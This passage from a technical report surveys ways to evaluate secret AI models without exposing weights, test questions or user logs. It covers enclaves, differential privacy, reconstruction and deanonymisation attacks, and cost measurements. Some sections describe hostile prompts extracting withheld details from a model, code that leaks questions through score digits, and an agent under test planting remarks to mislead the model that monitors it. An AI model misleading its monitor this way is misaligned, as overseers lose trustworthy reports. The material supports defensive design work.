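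The evaluator's questions are much less safe. A good compression program could probably fit a 100-word question into about 1,000 bits, so hidden inference code that controlled the score could leak the question in 100 runs. The evaluator might notice that the scores were false, but the owner could instead alter only the last digit of each score, which carries about three bits, and leak the question in around 300 runs. Limiting the number of runs and rounding the score would make this impractical.

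Shumailov and colleagues suggest another way to check private code, which is to have a public model read it during attestation and check it against the other side's concerns. They describe the result as a "soft guarantee". This method could help with code that doesn't fit an allow-list, like some of the proprietary functions in the Gemini pilot. However, a programmer who wanted to steal questions would presumably try to write code that the model wouldn't flag.

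### Rules for checking results

Statistical offices and medical data services have checked researchers' outputs for decades, and some of their rules would suit studies of chatbot logs. The best known is the minimum cell count, which blocks any figure based on fewer than a set number of people, often 5 or 10. Suppose 40 users in a small town asked a chatbot about infections, 37 of them about flu and 3 about HIV. The rule would hide the 3. But a reader who can see the 40 and the 37 can subtract to find it, so the checker has to hide one of those figures too.

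A total can reveal one contributor's data even when it covers many contributors. If 50 companies used a million tokens between them and one of them used 950,000, the total is close to that company's own use. Checkers therefore also look for totals that come mostly from one or two contributors.

These rules protect the people in a dataset. They don't help much with model weights, where the number of people behind a figure is irrelevant. A cap on output size is more useful there, and can apply to each request, to each researcher, or to everyone together, as in Bau's proposal. But a cap limits only the amount of information that leaves. A one-kilobyte limit would make it very hard to steal a large model, but someone could still easily steal a test question.

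People have traditionally applied these rules by hand. At OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' code on English health records, trained staff check results before release. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a British project, automated the routine part of this work. Researchers use modified versions of the usual commands for making tables and fitting regressions. As each command runs, the software applies the rules and marks the output as passing, failing or needing review. A researcher can redesign a table that fails or argue for an exception, and a human checker makes the final decision.

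SACRO was designed for standard statistics, so a human would probably still have to judge something like a mean activation difference. It may be hard to find someone with the right knowledge. Someone trained on health tables knows about subtraction attacks but may not know what activations reveal about a model, and a machine learning engineer could easily understand activations but not subtraction attacks. Either might miss something when checking forty outputs in a day. Two researchers could also submit requests that are harmless separately but reveal a secret when combined, and different checkers might review them.

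The owner's staff know best what would reveal its secrets, but they have a conflict of interest. If they check the results, they see any embarrassing finding before the public does, and they could delay it by claiming that it reveals too much. One solution is for both sides to agree on the exact form of the output before the run and allow the checker to reject only results that break the agreement. An intermediary could do the checking instead, but it would see results derived from both sides' secret material.

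### Language models as readers

Some questions require understanding secret material, which cell counts and size caps can't do. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, when the company doesn't want to show its code. Both could agree on a language model, a fixed prompt and two permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The model would read the code and the database in an isolated environment, and only its answer would come out.

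Limiting the model's answer to one of two words is a strong protection, because each answer reveals at most one bit even if somebody completely fools the model. Both sides also have to agree on a fixed prompt, or the regulator could reconstruct a password by asking about one letter at a time.

The limit doesn't make the answer correct. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, whether the points in a small network had been coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. Current models would probably do much better. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at writing a program to check the colouring, which suggests that the model should leave exact questions to ordinary software.

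Duddu and He built a working system that allows free-text answers. A model inside an enclave answers questions about a private document and is meant to withhold certain details, such as names. They trained the model to resist attempts to extract them, and added a second model that reads each answer and rewrites it if it finds a leak. Hostile prompts got sensitive details out of one of the models, Ministral-8B, every time before these changes, 20% of the time after the training, and 3% of the time with the second model added. Across all the models and tasks they tested, the full system leaked in at most 5% of answers on average. Checking was slow, since the second model needed 8.6 seconds to read an answer that Ministral-8B had written in 1.9 seconds.

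A 3% leak rate would still be too high for a private benchmark, because an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. The real rate may be higher. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to catch leaks and to check whether any paraphrased leaks had got through, so it may have missed the same leaks both times. They also searched the answers for exact copies of the details, which avoids this problem but can't detect a paraphrase.

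In agent evaluations, a model in an enclave could read thousands of transcripts and report only how many of the successes involved reward hacking, so neither side would need to see the other's secrets. But the agent under test wrote much of that text and could have included remarks that mislead the model reading it. The two sides would probably still want a person to read a small random sample, so they would need to agree beforehand to reveal those transcripts.

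## Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy measures how much a long series of releases about people, such as figures drawn from usage logs, reveals in total. Minimum cell counts don't measure this, because a checker applies them to one table at a time.

### Why removing names isn't enough

The older way to release records about people is to delete the names, but ordinary facts can still identify people in combination. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, and Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, identified known users among them using the public film site IMDb.

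Conversations contain much more detail than film ratings. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which a scientist seemed to describe published work and had an AI agent search the web for that work. The agent found the publication in six cases. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents to process. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

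In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches. They couldn't measure how many people they had missed, because the dataset doesn't include the true identities. So they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that AI agents could solve. At least one agent still identified 85.3% of the sample. These people had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so the rate for ordinary chatbot users is probably much lower.

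Text can also reveal private facts about a person who is never identified. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated things like their age or gender, then asked a language model to guess those facts from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. However, it relied heavily on stereotypes and misclassified half of the women as men.

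### Rebuilding a dataset from its totals

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that publishing enough accurate totals gives away the individual records, even if every total is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks behind this result.

Suppose a server holds the logs of 100 users. An attacker knows each user's age, town and job, and wants to know who asked about bankruptcy. He can ask how many people in any group did so, and the server's answer is always within 5 of the true count. He asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5.

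The true list fits, so he will find at least one that does. Any other list that fits must be close to the true one. Suppose a list has "no" for 11 people who did ask about bankruptcy. One of his questions covered exactly those 11 people. The true answer was 11, so the server answered at least 6. The list gives 0, which is more than 5 away, so it doesn't fit. A list that fits can therefore have at most 10 wrong noes and, by the same argument, at most 10 wrong yeses, so he gets at least 80 people right.

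This attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible in practice. The second attack asks about random groups, and the number of questions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of people. But the errors must be well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a dataset of 10,000 people. The attacker finds the list by linear programming, a standard way of solving many inequalities at once. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports solving each such problem on a laptop in under four seconds.

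Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried reconstruction on a national scale in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables the Census Bureau had published to rebuild records giving each person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With age given as a range, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every record was right in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people.

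In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) had objected to the Bureau's earlier claims, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so finding one proves little. The objection is good where the tables leave several possibilities open, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) similarly cautions that Dinur and Nissim's theory doesn't make every database uniquely reconstructible. The objection is much weaker for the blocks where an attacker can confirm the records.

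Blocking reconstruction isn't enough to protect privacy either. A server that answered every question using data from one random half of the users would stop an attacker from reconstructing 80% of the records, but it could expose everyone in that half.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release, and the procedure has to involve chance. Call the procedure *M*, and let *D* and *D*′ be neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one of them also contains one more person's data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible results,

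Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The inequality must hold in both directions, whichever dataset has the extra person.

Epsilon limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result is more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with Ana's data as without it. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Ana was in the logs could become at most 73% sure. If ε is 10, the observer could become 99.995% sure, so the guarantee gives almost no protection in the worst case.

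Delta (δ) is a small extra probability by which a procedure may exceed the limit. A procedure that picks one record at random from a million and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, yet it always exposes somebody. Designers therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of people.

The guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, so a future search engine or a leaked customer list can't weaken it. It also survives post-processing, as *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) notes, so nobody can make a released private result less private by analysing it without going back to the data.

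### Noise for a count of conversations

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to the true answer. The amount depends on the sensitivity of the question, the most that one person could change the answer:

Δ = max |*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D*′)|, over all neighbouring *D* and *D*′.

The Laplace mechanism draws its noise from a distribution with density 1/(2*b*) · exp(−|*x*|/*b*), where the scale *b* is Δ/ε. Adding one person shifts this curve by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/*b*) = e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

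Suppose a chatbot's owner wants to publish how many conversations were about tax. One user might have had 5,000 of them, and hiding that user's contribution would take a great deal of noise. The owner therefore counts at most 10 conversations per user, which makes the sensitivity 10. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14 (√2 times the scale).

If the true count is 12,000, the standard deviation is about 0.1% of the count, too little for readers to notice. If the true count is 30, the standard deviation is 47% of it, and the published count would be negative about one time in 40. NIST, the American standards institute, lists the larger effect on small groups as a hazard of differential privacy. This effect is a particular problem for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviour. The cap also lowers the count by ignoring some of the heaviest users'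 conversations, and changing the amount of noise won't correct that.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. This mechanism can never satisfy the definition with δ = 0, according to *Differentially Private Bayesian Programming* (2016). It is useful for releasing many numbers at once because its sensitivity is measured by straight-line distance. If one user can change each of 100 counts by 10, the changes add up to 1,000, but the straight-line distance is √(100 × 10²) = 100.

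### Spending the budget

Each release from the same data uses up some privacy. The ε values of all the releases add up under basic composition, as do the δ values, so the owner has a total budget to divide among them. If the owner publishes 100 topic counts under a total ε of 1 and splits it evenly, each count gets ε = 0.01. The noise scale rises to 10/0.01 = 1,000 and the standard deviation to about 1,414. That is about 12% of the count of 12,000 and 47 times the count of 30, which makes the smaller count unusable.

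Adding up the ε values overstates the privacy loss, because the 100 results are unlikely to all reveal as much as possible about the same person. Advanced composition lets ε grow more slowly in exchange for a larger δ, as *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) explains. With δ at one in a million, the standard formula allows each count an ε of about 0.018, and the standard deviation falls to about 770. *Solo* (2021) mentions two variants, Rényi and zero-concentrated differential privacy, that bound the total loss even more tightly.

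Capping each user's total contribution can reduce the noise far more. The calculation assumed that a user could contribute 10 conversations to every topic. If the owner instead keeps only 10 conversations per user in total and files each under one topic, a user can change the 100 counts by a combined total of at most 10. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives the rule that the noise scale for a list of answers depends on this combined change. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of 14, and the owner doesn't need to split the privacy budget among the counts.

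This works only if the owner knows all the questions beforehand. A researcher who asks forty questions in sequence, each depending on the last answer, would have to divide the budget among them. She also shares it with every other researcher who uses the same logs. Once they have used up the budget, the owner has to refuse further questions or weaken the guarantee.

Even a list of topics can expose someone, for example if one topic is a lawsuit against a named bakery. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that chooses the topics privately. A language model writes a few keywords for each conversation. The system limits the number of keywords per conversation, adds noise to the count for each keyword, and discards keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. A language model then turns the remaining keywords into topics. The system repeats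 these steps to find subtopics, and the total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for each level.

With a smaller budget, fewer keywords remain and the topics become more general. If none remain, the language model generates topics from its training alone, so they give a researcher no information about the logs. In the Google team's own tests, Calliope performed better with small budgets than the system in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), which uses private clustering to group conversations.

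### Whose data counts as one unit

The definition depends on what the extra item in *D* is. It could be a message, a conversation or everything a user has ever written. Calliope's formal guarantee covers one document, such as a conversation, though its designers say the method can also protect a person.

In the tax example, protecting a single conversation would reduce the sensitivity from 10 to 1. The standard deviation would fall to 1.4 at the same ε, but the protection would be much weaker. Someone who had discussed her illness in 50 conversations would have a guarantee of ε = 50 across all of them. Protecting single messages would give even weaker protection, because people repeat themselves within a conversation.

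| Release, with a total ε of 1 | Unit | Standard deviation | Share of a count of 12,000 | Share of a count of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One count, no cap | Conversation | 1.4 | 0.01% | 5% |
| One count, 10 conversations per user | User | 14 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 100 counts, 10 per user on each topic | User | 1,414 | 12% | 4,700% |
| 100 counts, 10 per user in total | User | 14 | 0.1% | 47% |

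A reader therefore can't compare two values of ε without knowing their units and the period each one covers. A limit of ε = 1 per user per week adds up to 52 over a year. User-level protection covers accounts rather than people, so a person with two accounts gets half the protection. If a mother describes her son's illness to a chatbot, he is protected only as far as the noise hides her contribution, and less so if other relatives have also written about him.

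### Who adds the noise

In the central model, one organisation holds the raw data and adds noise to what it releases. Users have to trust that organisation, and NIST warns that the stored data isn't necessarily protected if someone hacks the server. The outside researcher has to trust the organisation too, because the noise makes a slightly falsified count hard to detect. An attested enclave could reduce both problems by running an agreed program that counts the conversations and adds the noise.

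In the local model, each user's device adds noise before sending anything. A simple version comes from a 1965 survey method. To answer a sensitive yes-or-no question, a person flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

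In the local model, nobody needs to trust the collector, but the noise is much greater because every person adds some. With a million users, the estimated number of yeses has a standard deviation of 866, compared with about 1.3 for a central count with the same ε. The local model is also awkward for ordinary chatbots, because their owners have to process the full conversation to reply.

### Private training and synthetic text

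Differentially private training applies the same idea to a model. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example and moves the weights in the average direction. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which caps each example's influence just as the owner capped each user's conversations. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Thousands of training steps use the same data, so tight accounting of the total privacy loss is essential. If the program limits the gradient of each conversation separately, the guarantee covers only individual conversations. Protecting a user requires grouping all her conversations before applying the limit.

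An owner could fine-tune a model on its logs in this way and then use it to generate artificial conversations. Because of differential privacy's post-processing property, researchers could read any number of these without using more of the budget. This would suit exploratory research, for which counts work poorly. The conversations would also be a more realistic mock asset than invented rows in a table.

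The artificial conversations can preserve only patterns that many real ones share. A rare kind of misuse may be missing from them, and a striking example might come from the model's earlier training instead of the logs. A researcher who finds something would still need to check it with a differentially private count on the real data. The privacy guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning, so if the original model had already learned from the same logs without protection, it could repeat them.

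### What remains exposed

Differential privacy is designed to let facts about groups be learned. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the aim as learning the overall statistical properties of a database while protecting individuals. If a release shows that most people who ask a chatbot about a certain drug have epilepsy, an employer could infer that an employee who asked about it probably has epilepsy, even if her conversations were never in the dataset.

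A company's secrets are also shared by a group, so protecting each person individually may not protect them. If 500 employees of a drug company each have 10 conversations about an unannounced product, the count is 5,000, while the standard deviation of the noise is still 14. The release would reveal the product even though it hides each employee's contribution. Treating the company as the unit of privacy would raise the sensitivity to 5,000 and the standard deviation to about 7,071, which is too much noise for the counts of most other topics to be useful.

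A model's weights aren't one person's record, so a differentially private release of logs doesn't limit what anyone can learn about the weights. Training with differential privacy hides how one conversation affected the weights, but someone could still copy the resulting model or extract it through repeated queries, so the owner also needs caps on output.

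## Measured costs in time, money and accuracy

Differential privacy makes results less accurate but adds little computing time to a simple count. Enclaves and cryptography mainly slow the computation down. A well-configured enclave runs a language model nearly as fast as an ordinary server, but multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption can take minutes per token.

### Slowdown on confidential GPUs

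The companies that sell confidential computing report small slowdowns. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), a study from the company Phala, put the slowdown below 5% for most typical queries. A later version, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), raised the figure to under 7%. NVIDIA reports in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026) that protected GPUs run at 98% of normal performance.

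Other measurements vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that H100s lost 4–8% of their throughput, the number of tokens they produce per second. The loss shrank with longer inputs or larger batches (more requests handled together by the GPU). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found throughput losses of about 15% with one model and 17.5% with another on a single rented H100. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal one. The first token also took 22–28% longer to arrive.

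Asad and Grunseid's tests on newer B200 chips suggest why the figures disagree. The loss on a single GPU was as high as 39% with standard software and under 1% with patched software. They work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in the result, but they used the same machine, disks and model for each comparison and changed only the protection. In this table, the H100 rows come from Wang and colleagues and the B200 rows from Asad and Grunseid.

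| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Standard software, 16 requests at once | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Standard software, 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | 0.6% at most |
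| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 B200 | Patched, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Patched, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Patched, 128 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Patched, 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200 | Patched, 4,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 11.1% |
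| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200 | Patched, 32,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 1.9% |

Model size explains little of the variation in lost throughput, since the largest model lost 2% in one test and one of the smallest lost 39%. The software matters most, and the patches weren't yet standard when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. An evaluator who installs an ordinary package and turns on the protection could therefore lose a third of her throughput.

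When a model runs on several GPUs, the overhead of encryption also depends on the length of the answers. Reading the prompt creates a burst of traffic between the GPUs, which adds relatively high overhead to encrypt, while writing the answer creates much less traffic. A multiple-choice test, where the model reads a long question and writes one letter, would probably have high overhead. Long agent runs should have less. MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable performance loss with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

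### Where the time goes

A protected GPU calculates at almost full speed. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a protected B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from its encrypted link to the CPU.

The processor sends instructions to the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In their test of a 9-billion-weight model, the software sent about 185 instructions per step, and each step generated one token for every request in the batch. Together these delays add about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 milliseconds they measured. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without encryption, so throughput fell by a third.

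Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a whole step and sending it to the GPU as one instruction. In an artificial test, this reduced the protected GPU's time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

Copying results back to the processor causes a similar problem, because with encryption the GPU has to wait for each copy to finish. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Phala traced 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 copying operations that each took 44 times as long as normal. Moving the copying to a separate worker program recovered up to 92% of the lost throughput.

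Running a model across several GPUs also requires encrypting the traffic between them, which slowed those connections by 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Software can't remove this slowdown, but engineers can reduce it by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs at 94% of its eight-GPU speed, and encryption slowed it about half as much. Training involves more of this traffic, and on eight GPUs it took 11–13% longer in the better configurations, which gives a rough idea of the slowdown to expect in fine-tuning.

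None of these studies tested interpretability research. An experiment that reads or changes activations partway through a step might prevent the software from sending that step as one instruction, and every activation it saves has to cross the slow link. Such experiments could therefore slow down much more than a benchmark does.

Loading a model is also slower, because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test, compared with 51.6 without protection, though another of their tests reached about 10. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.5-397B takes up 397 gigabytes. Sending it through one link would take nearly two minutes at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with eight seconds without protection. Several GPUs can load their parts at the same time, which shortens the wait.

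A two-minute delay hardly matters for a benchmark that loads one model, but it would matter more to someone comparing twenty checkpoints or sharing one GPU among several models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) studied GPU sharing by repeatedly swapping models in and out of one H100. Wang and colleagues report that the study found slower swaps and lower throughput with the protection on.

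### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built specifically for evaluations, whereas the studies discussed so far measured general computing speed. The model's owner supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted test questions and code, and the enclave publishes a signed score.

The experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service, which had no GPU. The model's weights were rounded to 4 bits to fit in memory. The experiment used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (which checks for toxic replies). It compared the enclave with two unprotected versions of the same setup and with an unrounded copy of the model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

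| Measure | Enclave, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | Unprotected GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Copying the model into the enclave takes up to two more minutes.

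The enclave cost about twice as much as the unprotected four-core version because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine and could give the enclave only half of it. Encryption contributed little to the difference. With the same number of cores, the enclave was 10% slower than the unprotected version. *Confidential LLM Inference* similarly found throughput losses below 10% for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights in processor enclaves.

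According to the paper's price table, running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The text gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times, but in the table that is the ratio for the unprotected four-core version. The paper predicts that a version with a protected GPU would reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The later GPU measurements suggest it could be far lower.

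The loss of accuracy also seems to come mostly from the limited memory. With 500 questions, chance can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, so the scores of the three processor versions may differ only by chance. The 7.5-point gap between the enclave and the GPU is less likely to be chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the rounded weights and a smaller context size. The enclave also lost some marks because the grading program couldn't read its answers, and excluding those answers raises its score to 57.4%. An evaluator who published the 51.4% score would understate the accuracy of the model customers use.

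A processor enclave can also work with an ordinary GPU. In *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), the enclave adds noise to the data, sends the large multiplications to the GPU, and removes the effect of the noise from the results. With models of 3 to 4 billion weights, this was almost twice as fast as running everything in the enclave. The method hides the prompts, but not the weights, from whoever operates the GPU, so it could suit an owner that runs its own model on an evaluator's secret questions.

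### Encrypted inference

Cryptographic methods are much slower. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for generative models run this way. PUMA, an earlier system in which three parties compute on secret shares, takes five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B.

Developers mostly test these systems on short texts. Most of the earlier systems that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare in *FESC* had run on no more than 128 tokens. In a transformer, each token attends to the others, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,048 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 128 but has 256 times as many pairs.

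Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using Mamba, an architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to text length. They used homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and multi-party computation for most of the other functions. A 12-layer model took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one A100 GPU, or 36.0 minutes on four. After fine-tuning to compensate for the approximations, its accuracy was close to that of the unencrypted model.

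This was the longest text that any system in their comparison had processed completely on a single GPU. But the model is small and makes a single prediction about the document, such as its category. The security proof also assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

Researchers can now run encrypted inference on larger models as well. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on an encrypted 128-token input, using one H100 GPU (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*). *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that automatically divides encrypted inference among several GPUs. This can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the computation someone has to pay for.

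### Proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs have improved faster, partly because the owner can run the model normally and produce the proof afterwards. zkLLM, a system from 2024, is a common point of comparison. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 2.4 seconds to check it.

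For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds for the proof and 986 seconds for the commitment. It treats both as times per token and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days for the proofs and 23 days for the commitments.

That estimate is probably about 2,000 times too high. *Sable* (2026) lists zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. For 13 billion weights, that is 0.39 seconds per token, which matches the 803 seconds if that proof covered about 2,048 tokens. One proof can cover many tokens because, once an answer is complete, the owner can pass the whole text through the model at once and prove that single pass. The owner also needs to commit to the weights only once.

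With Qwen2.5-32B, the system in *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a better GPU. The system also reproduces the model's rounding exactly, whereas zkLLM approximates some functions. However, it doesn't yet hide the weights, so the owner of a closed model couldn't use it. *Sable* also reports that FlashProve, which hides the weights, took 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight and token on an H100. FlashProve ran a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

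Owners can also divide the work. *NanoZK* (2026) describes separate proofs for each layer, which many machines can produce at the same time.

The training-data test by Liang and colleagues, in which the owner proves how well its model predicts a text, took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Both figures are sums of separate tests at 512 tokens, so a complete system could be slower. The commitment for the larger model would take about another half hour.

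*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The owner commits to every intermediate value in a run, then reveals a small sample for the verifier to recalculate. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. But each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the model's weights, so an owner might accept one check and would probably refuse thousands.

### One benchmark under each method

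If a model writes 500 tokens for each of a benchmark's 12,000 prompts, it writes 6 million tokens in total. This takes 1 hour 40 minutes at 1,000 tokens a second and 69 days at one token a second. This table gives measured speeds in place of those round numbers.

| Method | Model | Hardware | Speed | Time for 6 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 994 tokens/s | 1 h 41 min |
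| GPU enclave | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 820 tokens/s | 2 h 2 min |
| No protection | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 2,171 tokens/s | 46 min |
| GPU enclave | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 2,010 tokens/s | 50 min |
| Processor enclave | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 4 processor cores | 1.84 tokens/s | 38 days |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B | Three parties' servers | 5 min/token | 57 years |
| zkLLM proof | Llama-2-13B | 1 A100 | 0.39 s/token | 27 days |
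| *Sable* proof, weights not hidden | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 newer GPU | 0.015–0.024 s/token | 26–40 hours |

The proof times exclude the time the model needs to write the answers. They also exclude the prompts, which a proof has to cover too. Homomorphic encryption has no directly comparable row because Zhu and colleagues' model makes one prediction per document. Running that model on 12,000 encrypted documents of 2,048 tokens each would take 644 days on one A100.

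If every GPU costs $3 an hour, the H100 run costs about $5 without protection and $6 with it. The run on eight B200s costs about $18 without protection and $20 with it. At Schnabl and colleagues' prices, their enclave would cost $348 and their unprotected GPU about $7. The zkLLM proofs would cost nearly $2,000 and the *Sable* proofs roughly $80 to $120.

The multi-party run would take 500,000 hours, which would cost $1.5 million even if the servers together cost only $3 an hour. Running the prompts on 1,000 copies of the system would cut the time to three weeks but cost the same amount.

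For a benchmark of this size, an enclave is therefore the only one of these methods that can hide both the questions and the weights at a reasonable cost. Multi-party computation might still suit a very small test. At PUMA's speed, a hundred short multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take a little over eight hours.

Proofs are becoming practical for public tests of secret models. If FlashProve's speed held for a model with 100 billion active weights, proving 6 million tokens would take about four days on one H100.

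### What the speed tests leave out

None of these studies reports how many hours its engineers worked, which is the biggest omission, though Schnabl and colleagues list some of the difficulties they faced. Their enclave had no permanent storage and needed much more memory than the file sizes suggested, so they had to send in the weights after it started. They also report limited documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software for many enclave platforms.

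Debugging is also harder on a protected GPU. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA's tools for finding slow code disable themselves there, because detailed timings could reveal secrets. One of their early tests showed a 16% loss instead of the true 2% because an earlier program had left the GPU in a bad state, so they began restarting the machine between tests.

If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two weeks on the setup, that costs $8,000, compared with about $1 for the enclave's extra computing time on the H100. Most of this work doesn't need repeating for each test, so an organisation that runs many evaluations could spread the cost across them. A university group that wants to run one benchmark would have to bear the full setup cost unless an intermediary maintains a system that several groups share.

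Speed tests also exclude most of the steps before and after a run. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or enclave startup time, and reviewing code and approving results can take longer than either.

Very large models could also be slower than these figures suggest. A model that needs several servers has to send data between them. With protection on, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so the data takes a slower route through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid ran all their tests on a single server with eight GPUs, so they didn't measure this effect.

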